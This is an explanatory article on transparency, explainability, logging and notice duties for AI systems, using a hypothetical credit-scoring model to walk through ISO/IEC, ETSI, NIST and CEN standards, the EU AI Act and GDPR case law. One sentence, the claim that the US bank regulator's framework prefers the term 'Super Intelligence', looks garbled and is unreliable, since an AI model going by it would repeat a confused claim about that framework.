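# Transparency requirements for AI systems and the technical components that support explainability

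## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

An AI system is transparent when the people concerned with it receive the relevant information about it. Depending on their role, they may need to know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its developers built it for, which data they used, how often it errs, what it did on a particular day, or why it produced a particular result. Laws, standards and ethics guidelines now call for such information about systems that help to decide on loans, job applications or medical diagnoses. Developers supply it through manuals, event logs and newer tools, such as programs that compute a reason for another program's output.

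In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a trained model to score loan applicants on their income, debt ratio (debts relative to income) and missed payments. The average score is 60, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 50. One applicant with three missed payments scores 40 and is refused. So far, anyone outside the lender could know only how this score compares with the average and the cut-off.

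### Why open code and open weights are not enough

The refusal would be easier to explain if it came from conventional software. A programmer would have written a rule, for instance that three missed payments lead to a refusal, and anyone able to read the code could find it. Instead of writing such a rule, the developers of a trained model collect records of past loans, choose a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights), and run a procedure that changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit the records. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, closely links the new risks of AI to the fact that an AI application's behaviour comes from large volumes of data rather than from a fixed set of programmed rules.

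Suppose the lender published everything, including the model's code and weights. The code would show how the model multiplies and adds, but it might look much the same if the model had learned to recommend films. The weights contain what the model has learned about borrowers, but in a large network hardly any single number represents something a person could name. A reader could repeat the whole calculation, get 40 again, and still not know what about this applicant lowered the score.

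How transparent an AI system is depends largely on the type of model. If the lender's model is a weighted sum of the three inputs, a person can calculate its output by hand using three weights and a constant. TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025), uses "simulatability" for people's ability to apply a system's criteria in their heads and obtain its output. People could not do this with a network of a million weights, even if it used the same three inputs.

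The popular phrase "black box" covers two separate obstacles to transparency, which ISO/IEC names separately. An outsider can obtain only the outputs of a *closed box*. An *opaque box* lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its structure and content do not hold its criteria in a form people can understand. Publishing the weights opens a closed box but does not make an opaque one any more interpretable. ISO/IEC notes that access alone is not enough and that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible. A system can also be closed without being opaque, as when a lender keeps a simple three-line scorecard as a trade secret.

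### Transparency, explainability, interpretability, traceability

*Transparency* is the broadest of the four terms. In standard 12792, which classifies what can be disclosed about an AI system, ISO/IEC (2025) describes transparency as the property "that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system", including its features, limitations, data and design choices. Stakeholders include anyone whom a decision can affect, so the refused applicant counts as well as the lender. The idea goes back to standard 22989, a general vocabulary of AI for experts and non-practitioners that first appeared in 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The older definition required that appropriate information be "made available"; for TS 6254, ISO/IEC replaced this with "communicated". A lender can make information available by putting a file in a corner of its website, but to communicate it, the lender has to make sure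 it reaches the applicant.

Words such as "relevant" and "appropriate" leave room to withhold information. ISO/IEC's examples are proprietary source code and the pay of the people who labelled a dataset, which may be private. It also distinguishes the transparency of a system from that of an organisation, which concerns how the organisation communicates its activities and decisions. The loan case needs both, because the model produced the 40 but people at the lender set the threshold at 50, and examining the model won't show why they chose that number.

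*Explainability* is narrower. The vocabulary standard defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a form that people can understand. The refused applicant would learn, for example, that missed payments lowered the score, and roughly by how much. The lender could be open about the model's purpose, training data and error rate and still be unable to tell the applicant this. ISO/IEC TS 6254 words the definition differently, saying that an explainable system enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. The audience matters because an explanation that satisfies a statistician may mean nothing to the applicant.

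ISO/IEC also distinguishes two things an explanation can express. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A *justification* gives grounds sufficient for the decision, whether or not they actually affected the system. "Three missed payments are enough for a refusal" might be a good justification even if the model had marked the applicant down mainly for the debt ratio. An applicant who has only the refusal letter cannot tell whether it gives a rationale or a justification.

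*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works. People can read an interpretable model directly, as with the weighted sum above. For a model that nobody can read, developers use a *post hoc explanation*, which they build by analysing the model after training. ISO/IEC acknowledges that usage is unsettled. TS 6254 uses "explainability" as the umbrella term for the whole field and draws no general distinction between it and interpretability, though some specialists do. The distinction is worth keeping because it separates models that people can read from models they know only through an explanation, which may be wrong.

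*Traceability* depends on records. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard on logging from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, defines it in general as the ability to trace a system and its history, from specification and testing through operation to retirement. The draft went out for comment in May 2026 and may still change. For the purposes of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, it defines the term more narrowly. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from its automatically generated logs to verify that it ran in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the loan case, traceability would let an investigator establish which version of the model scored the applicant, and when, but not why three missed payments weigh as much as they do. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness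 framework* covers logging and transparency in separate parts, which suggests that the European drafters see the difference.

### The same words in other mouths

A software engineer may understand "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) notes that in computer science, a transparent process can be one that works without the user being aware of it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, rejects that sense for AI and defines transparency as the property of an action to be "open to inspection with no hidden properties". This definition is stricter than the ISO/IEC one because it allows nothing to stay hidden, although ETSI exempts processes protected by intellectual property. It is also laxer because it doesn't require that anyone receive information about what is open to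 inspection.

ETSI prefers the term "explicability" to "explainability" because it considers it better British English, but it treats the two words as interchangeable. It explains the concept in plain language as the schoolteacher's instruction to show your working. Organisations also disagree about how explainability relates to transparency. ITI, a trade association of technology companies, counts explainability and interpretability among the forms that transparency can take, whereas ISO/IEC states in TS 6254 that its concept of explainability does not include transparency. Participants in an AI Standards Hub workshop wanted to include "meaningful" and "understandable" in the definition of transparency itself. They noted that under other definitions, which centre on disclosure, the information might be neither. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues,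 compares seven standards, guidelines and laws and finds no widely accepted definition of transparency. Anyone who reads a transparency requirement therefore has to check which meaning its drafters intended.

### Who needs to know what

Which information is relevant depends on whom it is for. In the loan case, at least five people or organizations have a claim to some of it.

| Who | What they need to find out |
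|---|---|
| The applicant | That an AI system produced the score; what counted against the application; whether the three missed payments on record are correct; what would have to change to reach 50 |
| The loan officer | How far to rely on a score of 40; for which kinds of applicant the model tends to err; when to overrule it; what to tell the applicant |
| The lender's auditor | Whether the model in use is the one the lender approved; who changed it and when; whether refusals follow the lender's own policy |
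| The regulator | Whether the system and the lender meet their legal duties, and what evidence there is for it |
| The developer | Whether the 40 is a mistake; if so, which part of the data or the model caused it, and how to repair it |

Under the EU AI Act, the lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A lender that buys its scoring software depends on the provider for much of what its staff and customers want to know. The lender can be both provider and deployer if it builds the software itself.

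The loan officer is in a similar position to a judge who has a computed bail-risk score, one of the examples ISO/IEC gives. The judge wants to know whether to use the tool at all and then how reliable the score is in a given case. Such users also have to defend their actions to other people, and citing the score alone is a poor defence.

The developer and the applicant differ most in the explanations they need. A developer can change the system, so an explanation of its inner workings is useful, however technical. The applicant can change only some of the inputs. ISO/IEC concludes that explanations for people like the applicant work better when they stress what those people can understand and control, and it accepts that comprehension may then take priority over faithfulness to the model's inner workings. Such an explanation can mislead the applicant. For example, the lender's letter might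 emphasize the debt ratio because the applicant can reduce debts but cannot undo missed payments, even though the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. The applicant might then pay off a loan, apply again, and be refused again.

### Four kinds of component

Developers and lenders can meet these needs with four kinds of component: documentation, logs, explanation modules and notices to users. ETSI distinguishes *static explicability*, which relies on what people have written down about a system, from *run-time explicability*, which relies on evidence the system collects while it operates. This distinction helps show what each component is good for.

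Documentation belongs to the static side and describes what the system is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where its limits lie. ETSI wants it to give a layperson a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps. ETSI therefore requires the documentation to state the system's purpose and the role AI plays in it, the source of the data and how its authenticity was checked, the reason for using each source, and who is liable for correcting errors. ETSI also strongly recommends explaining how the developers judged the quality of the data.

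ETSI illustrates this with a garden camera that distinguishes badgers from cats, dogs and foxes. A layperson can understand the camera's purpose and test it by having a dog walk past. Applicants who are refused credit can't run a similar test, because they can't reapply with a different payment history. They, or whoever takes up their complaint, therefore depend more on what the lender and the provider have put in writing.

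On the run-time side, a logging component automatically records events as the system operates, so that people can later establish what happened. ETSI defines run-time explicability as a service of the running system that gathers and preserves evidence about an action, including the data that contributed to it, to help determine whether the action was valid at the time. The lender's auditor can learn from the documentation that the model takes missed payments into account and where the payment records come from, but needs evidence from the run to establish whether the model received the right record for this applicant on the day of the refusal. ETSI makes the static part a prerequisite for the run-time part. A log entry that names a data source is of little use to a reader who cannot look up what the source is for.

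Documentation and logs don't necessarily explain why the applicant scored 40. An explanation module is the part of a system that produces a reason, for instance by estimating how much of the 20-point gap between the applicant's score and the average comes from the missed payments. ETSI treats explanation methods as a complement to its own requirements, and notes that some describe a whole model while others explain a single decision. The applicant needs an explanation of the single decision, but a regulator may want both kinds.

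Notices are technically the simplest of the four. They tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one helped make a decision about them. ITI counts this disclosure as a form of transparency in its own right. A notice to the applicant may be a single sentence in the refusal letter, but without it the applicant may never learn that there was a score to ask about.

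## Why is transparency a requirement of its own?

Most frameworks for AI list transparency as a separate requirement alongside fairness, safety and human oversight, even though logs, manuals, explanations and notices do not by themselves make the lender's model more accurate or its refusals fairer. The lender can accurately record a wrong score or clearly explain an unjust decision. The frameworks disagree about what transparency includes, and some philosophers and social scientists doubt that it can do what people expect of it.

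### Where the frameworks put it

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set seven requirements. Besides transparency, they cover human control over AI systems, reliable and safe technology, data protection and management, fair treatment of different groups, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the law and ethics of information technology, summarises what the group meant by transparency. *Traceability* means that developers document the data, labelling, algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision went wrong. *Explainability* covers human choices as well as the technical process. The lender would have to explain how the model arrived at 40, how far the score determines what its loan officers do, and why it uses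 a model at all. *Communication* means that people know they are dealing with an AI system and learn how accurate it is and what its limits are. Where fundamental rights require it, they can also ask to deal with a human instead.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) splits the European group's transparency in two. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations, also has a list of seven items, with "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another. For NIST, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached its decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means to the user. For the loan, transparency would cover the fact that a particular version of the model gave the applicant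 40 on a particular day. Explainability would cover how the missed payments entered the calculation, and interpretability would cover what a score of 40 implies about the risk of default.

The same lender would fare differently under the two schemes if it kept full logs and good documentation but could not explain individual scores. Under the NIST framework, it would do well on one characteristic and badly on another. Under the European guidelines, it would meet part of one requirement, and its accountability would be assessed separately.

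NIST is revising its framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes do not affect transparency. The 2023 text remains the basis for new work, such as the guidance for critical infrastructure that *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed in April.

The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks in the United States, uses a third arrangement in its framework for examining banks' use of AI (it prefers the term "Super Intelligence"). The framework covers credit decisions, so it would apply to a lender like the one in the example if it were a national bank. It separates documentation and auditability from reporting and transparency, and keeps both components separate from testing and human control.

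### One European draft becomes three

The European standards bodies have changed the boundaries between requirements while drafting standards to support the AI Act. The Commission asked them for standards on record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, lists as five separate items. The drafters initially combined some of them. CEN/CENELEC titled Part 1 of the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229-1, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", and that was still its scope in February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). At that time, Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness.

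In March a CEN/CENELEC project appeared for a separate part on "transparency and human oversight", and the May draft of Part 1 covered only logging. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy has since become Part 4 and robustness Part 5, so the series now follows the Commission's list item by item.

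This separation may be partly practical, since separate documents can move at separate speeds. The logging draft went out for comment in May and CEN/CENELEC's human-oversight draft reached German commenters in August, while the German edition of the transparency draft is dated January 2027. The subjects also overlap more than the titles suggest. The CEN/CENELEC logging draft has its own clauses on technical documentation and instructions for use, and one of its groups of events is meant to help deployers monitor a running system, which is a large part of human oversight.

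### What seven documents have in common

Genovesi and colleagues have made the most systematic comparison of how such documents treat transparency. They compared the European expert group's guidelines, the AI Act, the ISO/IEC vocabulary standard, a classification framework from the OECD, a specification from the German engineering association VDE, the Fraunhofer catalogue, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design. For each document, they answered 24 questions, such as whether it relates transparency to training data, with yes, no or unclear. At least two of them read every document. When the readers disagreed, a group of at least five decided, and if the group could not agree, they recorded the answer as "unclear".

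| What the document clearly does | Documents out of seven |
|---|---|
| Adapts transparency to its audience | 7 |
| Relates transparency to training data | 7 |
| Includes explaining particular outputs | 6 |
| Names affected people who are not users as an audience | 6 |
| Asks that users learn that the system uses AI | 5 |
| Relates transparency to limits and errors | 4 |
| Names testers and auditors as an audience | 4 |
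| Relates transparency to the operator's business interests | 3 |
| Names regulators or authorities as an audience | 2 |
| Names companies that build other products on the system as an audience | 1 |

The documents meet the refused applicant's needs fairly well but not the regulator's, since only the AI Act and the VDE specification clearly address public authorities. IEEE 7000 is the only document that leaves out explanations of single outputs, and the only one not written specifically for AI. The AI Act meets 21 of the 24 criteria, more than any other document in the comparison.

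No two of the documents have fully compatible notions of transparency. Genovesi and colleagues attribute this partly to the drafters, most of whom define transparency through the measures they propose without first settling what the measures are for. Even several experts reading together could not always establish what a document asks for, and about one answer in seven was recorded as "unclear".

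The counts describe these seven documents and support few conclusions beyond them. The study was a pilot, its selection of documents grew out of German standardisation work, and the group drew its 24 criteria from the same documents it then judged by them. Still, its result makes it harder to treat transparency as a single requirement. Genovesi and colleagues point out that an organisation can tell users about the AI, explain the processing to auditors, or give access to the model and its data without doing the other two. Transparency may cover several duties, in which case an argument for one need not support the others.

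### Accurate but opaque, open but unfair

The simplest argument for a separate requirement is that transparency and the other properties vary independently. Suppose the lender replaces its model with a large network that correctly predicts repayment for 95 borrowers in 100, but nobody can tell what drives a particular score. The new model is more accurate but less transparent. Another lender publishes a one-page scorecard that takes 15 points off anyone who lives in certain districts. Everyone can read the scorecard, but it is unfair. NIST similarly notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is.

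Because transparency is independent of accuracy, a rule on accuracy won't also make a system transparent. But that independence isn't enough to justify requiring transparency. The programming language of the lender's software is also independent of its accuracy, and no framework lists it as a requirement. The case for requiring transparency must also explain what people would lose if they had no information about the system.

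### Checking everything else

Without transparency, people could not check whether a system meets the other requirements. Suppose a lender states that its model wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants equally often in two groups of the population. To test this, a regulator needs the scores, the cut-off in force on each date, each applicant's group, and some evidence of who was creditworthy. If the lender kept none of this, nobody can verify the statement, even if it is true. Checking human oversight also requires records. Loan officers may have the power to overrule the score, but a regulator cannot tell whether they use it without a record of how often they do so.

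A Dutch case shows what can happen without such information. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) recounts how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims challenged the decisions, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some reportedly justified a decision by saying that the algorithm had said so. A fairness requirement already forbids this discrimination, but the missing information made it much harder for the victims to prove.

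The need to check AI systems justifies some parts of transparency better than others. An auditor can learn a good deal about a model without understanding how it works, for instance by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's district and comparing the scores. This test requires access to the system and a record of the results, but no explanation of any single score. Someone who cared only about checking could therefore require access and logs without requiring explanation modules.

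The argument also makes transparency a means to other ends, and one influential view holds that it is only a means. In *The Ethics of Information Transparency* (2009), the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi call transparency a "pro-ethical" condition, which can enable or impair ethical principles but is not one itself. Disclosure helps informed consent and accountability because both depend on information. False or excessive information can damage them, and publishing personal details damages privacy.

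A separate transparency requirement is useful even if transparency matters only as a means to other requirements, such as fairness and accuracy. A framework could instead attach a duty of information to each of those requirements, with fairness records under fairness and error rates under accuracy, but the same log entry may serve accuracy, fairness and oversight at once, so separate duties would duplicate some records and leave gaps between others. They would also cover only the faults that somebody had anticipated. For example, a faulty data feed might count missed payments twice for customers who have changed banks. The lender's fairness tests compare men with women and young with old, so they may never detect this, but an auditor reading the logs might. Companies have to keep accounts for similar reasons, though bookkeeping is also only a means to other ends.

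Turilli and Floridi's view is therefore compatible with a separate requirement. Genovesi and colleagues call transparency both an ethical value and a prerequisite for other principles. On Turilli and Floridi's view, however, success depends on whether people can use the information disclosed. A lender that publishes 400 pages has achieved little if no applicant, auditor or regulator can use them.

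### Reasons that a person can contest

Statistical checks can miss errors in individual decisions, because developers usually measure accuracy and fairness across many decisions. Suppose two of the three missed payments on a loan applicant's file belong to someone else with the same name. The lender's model may still be right 95 times in 100, with equal error rates across all groups, even though it refuses this applicant a loan. The applicant needs to know that missed payments counted, and that the file contains three of them, to object that two are wrong.

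One reason the European expert group gave for its demand is that people cannot properly contest a decision without such information. According to PANELFIT's summary, anyone whose life is significantly affected by an AI system should be able to demand a suitable explanation that is timely and adapted to what they can understand. The need to contest decisions is the strongest of the arguments for explaining single outputs. An applicant can usually object without understanding the whole model, as long as they know the main factors and the data behind them. But the explanation must be true, because an applicant who is wrongly told that the debt ratio was decisive will not think to check the payment record.

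Some would argue that the lender owes the applicant reasons even when the refusal is correct, out of respect for someone whose plans it has upset. That claim is harder to settle, but the practical case for giving applicants reasons they can contest doesn't depend on it.

The best-known counterargument comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and they use lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Their justification was evidence that patients got better, whereas persuasive theories have repeatedly led doctors to harmful treatments. If a system that nobody can explain detects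 more tumours than one that people can understand, insisting on the second could lead to avoidable deaths. London would instead restrict unexplainable systems to the specific tasks for which testing has shown them to be reliable.

This argument is strong where good tests exist, but a lender cannot test its scores as well as a clinical trial can test a treatment. A trial can follow both the patients who receive the treatment and those who do not. The lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, and never learns whether the applicant who scored 40 would have repaid. Its accuracy figure is therefore least reliable for the people it rejected, who are the ones with reason to complain. The lender's interests can also conflict with the applicant's. A doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, while a lender may be content to turn away many sound borrowers to avoid a few bad ones.

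London's argument is also compatible with most transparency requirements. London disputes the claim that every consequential decision needs an explanation from inside the model. A hospital that relies on proven accuracy still needs documentation of who tested the system, on which patients and for which task.

### When transparency conflicts with other aims

Transparency also needs its own heading because other requirements can outweigh it. The European guidelines, as PANELFIT reports them, accept that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and vice versa, although how often developers face that choice is disputed. Transparency can also conflict with privacy. A log detailed enough to reconstruct the refusal contains the applicant's finances, and an explanation that compares the applicant with similar borrowers may reveal something about theirs. It can conflict with security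 too, because a lender that publishes every weight helps fraudsters design applications that pass.

When transparency is a separate requirement, the lender can't choose the slightly more accurate network over the readable scorecard without recording that it gave up some transparency and explaining why. If transparency were only an aspect of accuracy, the lender would have nothing to justify. NIST takes a similar view of trade-offs in general. It says that measurements can reveal a trade-off, but that resolving it depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should do so openly and in a way they can justify.

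However, a framework can list transparency as a requirement and still give it little weight, or let trade secrets override it most of the time. Four of the seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared limit their transparency requirements to the current state of the art, so a provider may answer that no adequate method exists yet. Busuioc and colleagues, writing before the AI Act was final, found a more serious imbalance in the Commission's proposal. They read its rules on information as mainly about secrecy, with any disclosure going to a limited circle under confidentiality.

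### Seeing a system and governing it

Most of these arguments assume that whoever can see inside a system will understand it, and that whoever understands it can hold it to account. *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, questions this premise and lists ten limitations of transparency. For example, disclosure achieves little when those who receive it have no power to act on it, and an organisation can bury the important document under thousands of others. Systems also change, so examining last year's model may reveal little about this year's. The ideal of transparency also relies on individuals to carry out oversight by reading, understanding and responding to what is disclosed. Ananny and Crawford prefer to examine the whole system of people, institutions and technology rather than look inside the algorithm.

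Busuioc and colleagues reply that this criticism faults transparency for not doing something it was never meant to do. Making hidden things visible is the first phase of accountability. Courts, parliaments, regulators or journalists then have to take up the information, question the organisation and, if its answers fall short, see that consequences follow. When none of them acts, accountability has failed, and the remedy is to strengthen those institutions.

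This division of labour seems right, and it supports listing accountability separately, as the European guidelines do, rather than under a joint heading with transparency, as NIST does. The practical worry remains that a government under pressure to act may settle for making lenders publish documents, which burdens them much less than a regulator who can reverse their decisions. The applicant with the wrong payment record needs the information, but also needs somebody at the lender, or above it, who is obliged to correct the score.

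Busuioc and colleagues object to what transparency has become. They distinguish a logic of disclosure, in which outsiders see the original documents and data, from a logic of explanation, in which the organisation under scrutiny describes what it keeps hidden. In their view, the debate about AI has shifted from disclosure to explanation. The organisation then decides what outsiders hear, with no outside check on whether it is accurate. Once an explanation counts as enough, there also seems to be less reason to open the black box, and secrecy becomes easier to justify.

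The comparison of seven documents only partly supports this. Six include explanations of outputs, while three clearly relate transparency to the weights or features a model has learned, and three to business interests. But all seven relate it to training data, and six to technical properties such as code or models. The frameworks therefore still include disclosure, though often as documentation for selected readers, which is well short of the public access that Busuioc and colleagues have in mind.

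Disclosure cannot replace explanation either, and Busuioc and colleagues concede that it is necessary but insufficient. The applicant can do nothing with a file of weights, but an auditor with access to the model and its logs can test whether the debt ratio named in the refusal letter really lowered the score. Without that access, the applicant has only the lender's word that it did.

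## What does the law require to be disclosed, recorded and explained?

Outsiders can check the lender's claims only if someone is required to keep the evidence and hand it over. In the European Union, the AI Act creates most of the duties to document, record and inform, while data protection law gives the applicant a right to an explanation. The United States has no general law of this kind, but an older rule on credit refusals protects the applicant, and newer state laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information.

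### The AI Act, duty by duty

The AI Act requires the provider to document the system for the authorities and give the deployer instructions for using it. The deployer must keep the logs and inform the people affected, who receive less information than the authorities or the deployer.

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that the EU safety laws in Annex I already regulate. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26*, a software vendor's guide for deployers, notes that Annex III includes automated creditworthiness assessment, so the lender's model is high-risk.

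The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise the Act were behind schedule. They left the wording of the transparency articles almost unchanged.

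| Article | Who owes it | What they owe | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation showing that the system meets the requirements | National authorities and certification bodies | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | Nobody directly; provider, deployer and authorities use the logs | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
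| 13 | Provider | Output that the deployer can interpret, and instructions for use | Deployer | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control | Authorities, on request | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keeping the logs under its control; telling people that it uses the system in decisions about them | Authorities; affected persons | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for logs in products |
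| 50 | Provider or deployer | Notices, and marks or labels on AI-generated content | Users and the public | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, and a summary of the training content | Authorities, companies that build on the model, the public | 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation of an individual decision | The affected person who asks for it | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

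Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after these dates, because the rules cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a supplier could sell an unchanged scoring program to new lenders in 2029 without meeting any of the high-risk duties. Lenders do retrain their models as the data age, so whether the rules apply will often depend on when retraining counts as a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

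### What the provider writes down and the system records

*Annex IV* of the amended EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, the origin of its training data and signed test reports. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations that certify products. The refused applicant has no right to see any of it. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger companies, may now supply the same elements in a simplified form. The European Commission has yet to design this form, and notified bodies will have to accept it.

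Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the documentation if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they send their requests under the AI Act to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and it gets the documentation from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body looking into the lender's refusals would therefore have to wait for the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets it ask the lender directly.

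Article 12 requires automatic logging to be built into the system. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. Explaining a decision to the person concerned is not one of these purposes. The article sets a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, such as credit models, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

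Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers' logs. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on their internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market. If only the six-month minimum applied to the logs, an applicant who complained eight months after being refused might find that the record of the refusal had been deleted, even though the technical documentation was still available.

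*Article 13* requires the provider to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer, in this case the lender and its loan officers, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not specify how much transparency is sufficient. The instructions for use must state, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

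The instructions must also describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore doesn't oblige every provider to build an explanation module. A provider of a three-line scorecard could do without one, since any loan officer can read the scorecard, but a provider of a large neural network would find it hard to argue that the lender can interpret an output of 40 without an explanation.

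### Notices, marks and labels

Article 26 also requires the deployer of an Annex III system to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. The refused applicant needs this notice, but the duty to give it is among those postponed to December 2027.

Article 50 already applies, but it covers different situations. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists the duties of providers and deployers. Providers of systems that talk directly with people, such as chatbots, must build in a notice that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks on the systems' audio, image, video and text output. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest,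 unless somebody has reviewed its substance or exercised editorial control. Deployers must also inform people exposed to their use of emotion recognition or of systems that sort people by biometric features.

Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines for breaches of Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one accepted way to comply with the marking and labelling rules. Companies that don't sign it must show that their own methods are adequate.

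None of this helps the applicant much. The scoring model runs in the background and never communicates with the applicant, and the Commission excludes such systems from the duty to notify. If the applicant had applied through a chatbot, it would have had to identify itself as AI, but the applicant would still have learned nothing about the model that produced the score of 40. If a language model drafted the refusal letter, the text might carry an invisible mark, but the lender would not have to label it because a private letter is not a publication.

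### General-purpose models

A lender's scoring system may also build on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that summarises applicants' bank statements. The system's provider can then describe the whole system only if the model's provider supplies information about the model. *Article 53* therefore requires the model's provider to disclose different amounts of information to three audiences. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and national authorities can obtain the full technical documentation on request, including how the provider trained and tested the model. Companies that build on the model receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. The public gets a summary of the training content.

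Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture do not have to prepare the first two sets of documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still provide the public summary. The exemption is based on the assumption that public weights partly replace documentation. That assumption is doubtful for an opaque model, because a company can download every weight and still not know how the developers tested the model.

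Confidentiality rules bind the authorities that receive the documents, and the information provided to other companies is subject to trade secret protection. Busuioc and colleagues criticised the original proposal for directing disclosure mainly to a limited group. The final Act adds public summaries and notices, but the detailed evidence still stays within that group.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

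European data protection law offers the refused applicant more than the AI Act currently does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

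The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that she could not tell from this how her score had been produced. Its decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered that the agency had already told her enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court had to decide what the agency was required to tell her.

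An expert whom the Vienna court appointed drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The agency was also to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. The Vienna court believed that no one could verify the agency's account without this list.

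The Court of Justice did not adopt the list as its standard. According to the CJEU's press release, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The description must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor an account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the applicant that it considered income, debt ratio and missed payments, and then explain which of these lowered the score and how many fewer missed payments would have raised it to 50.

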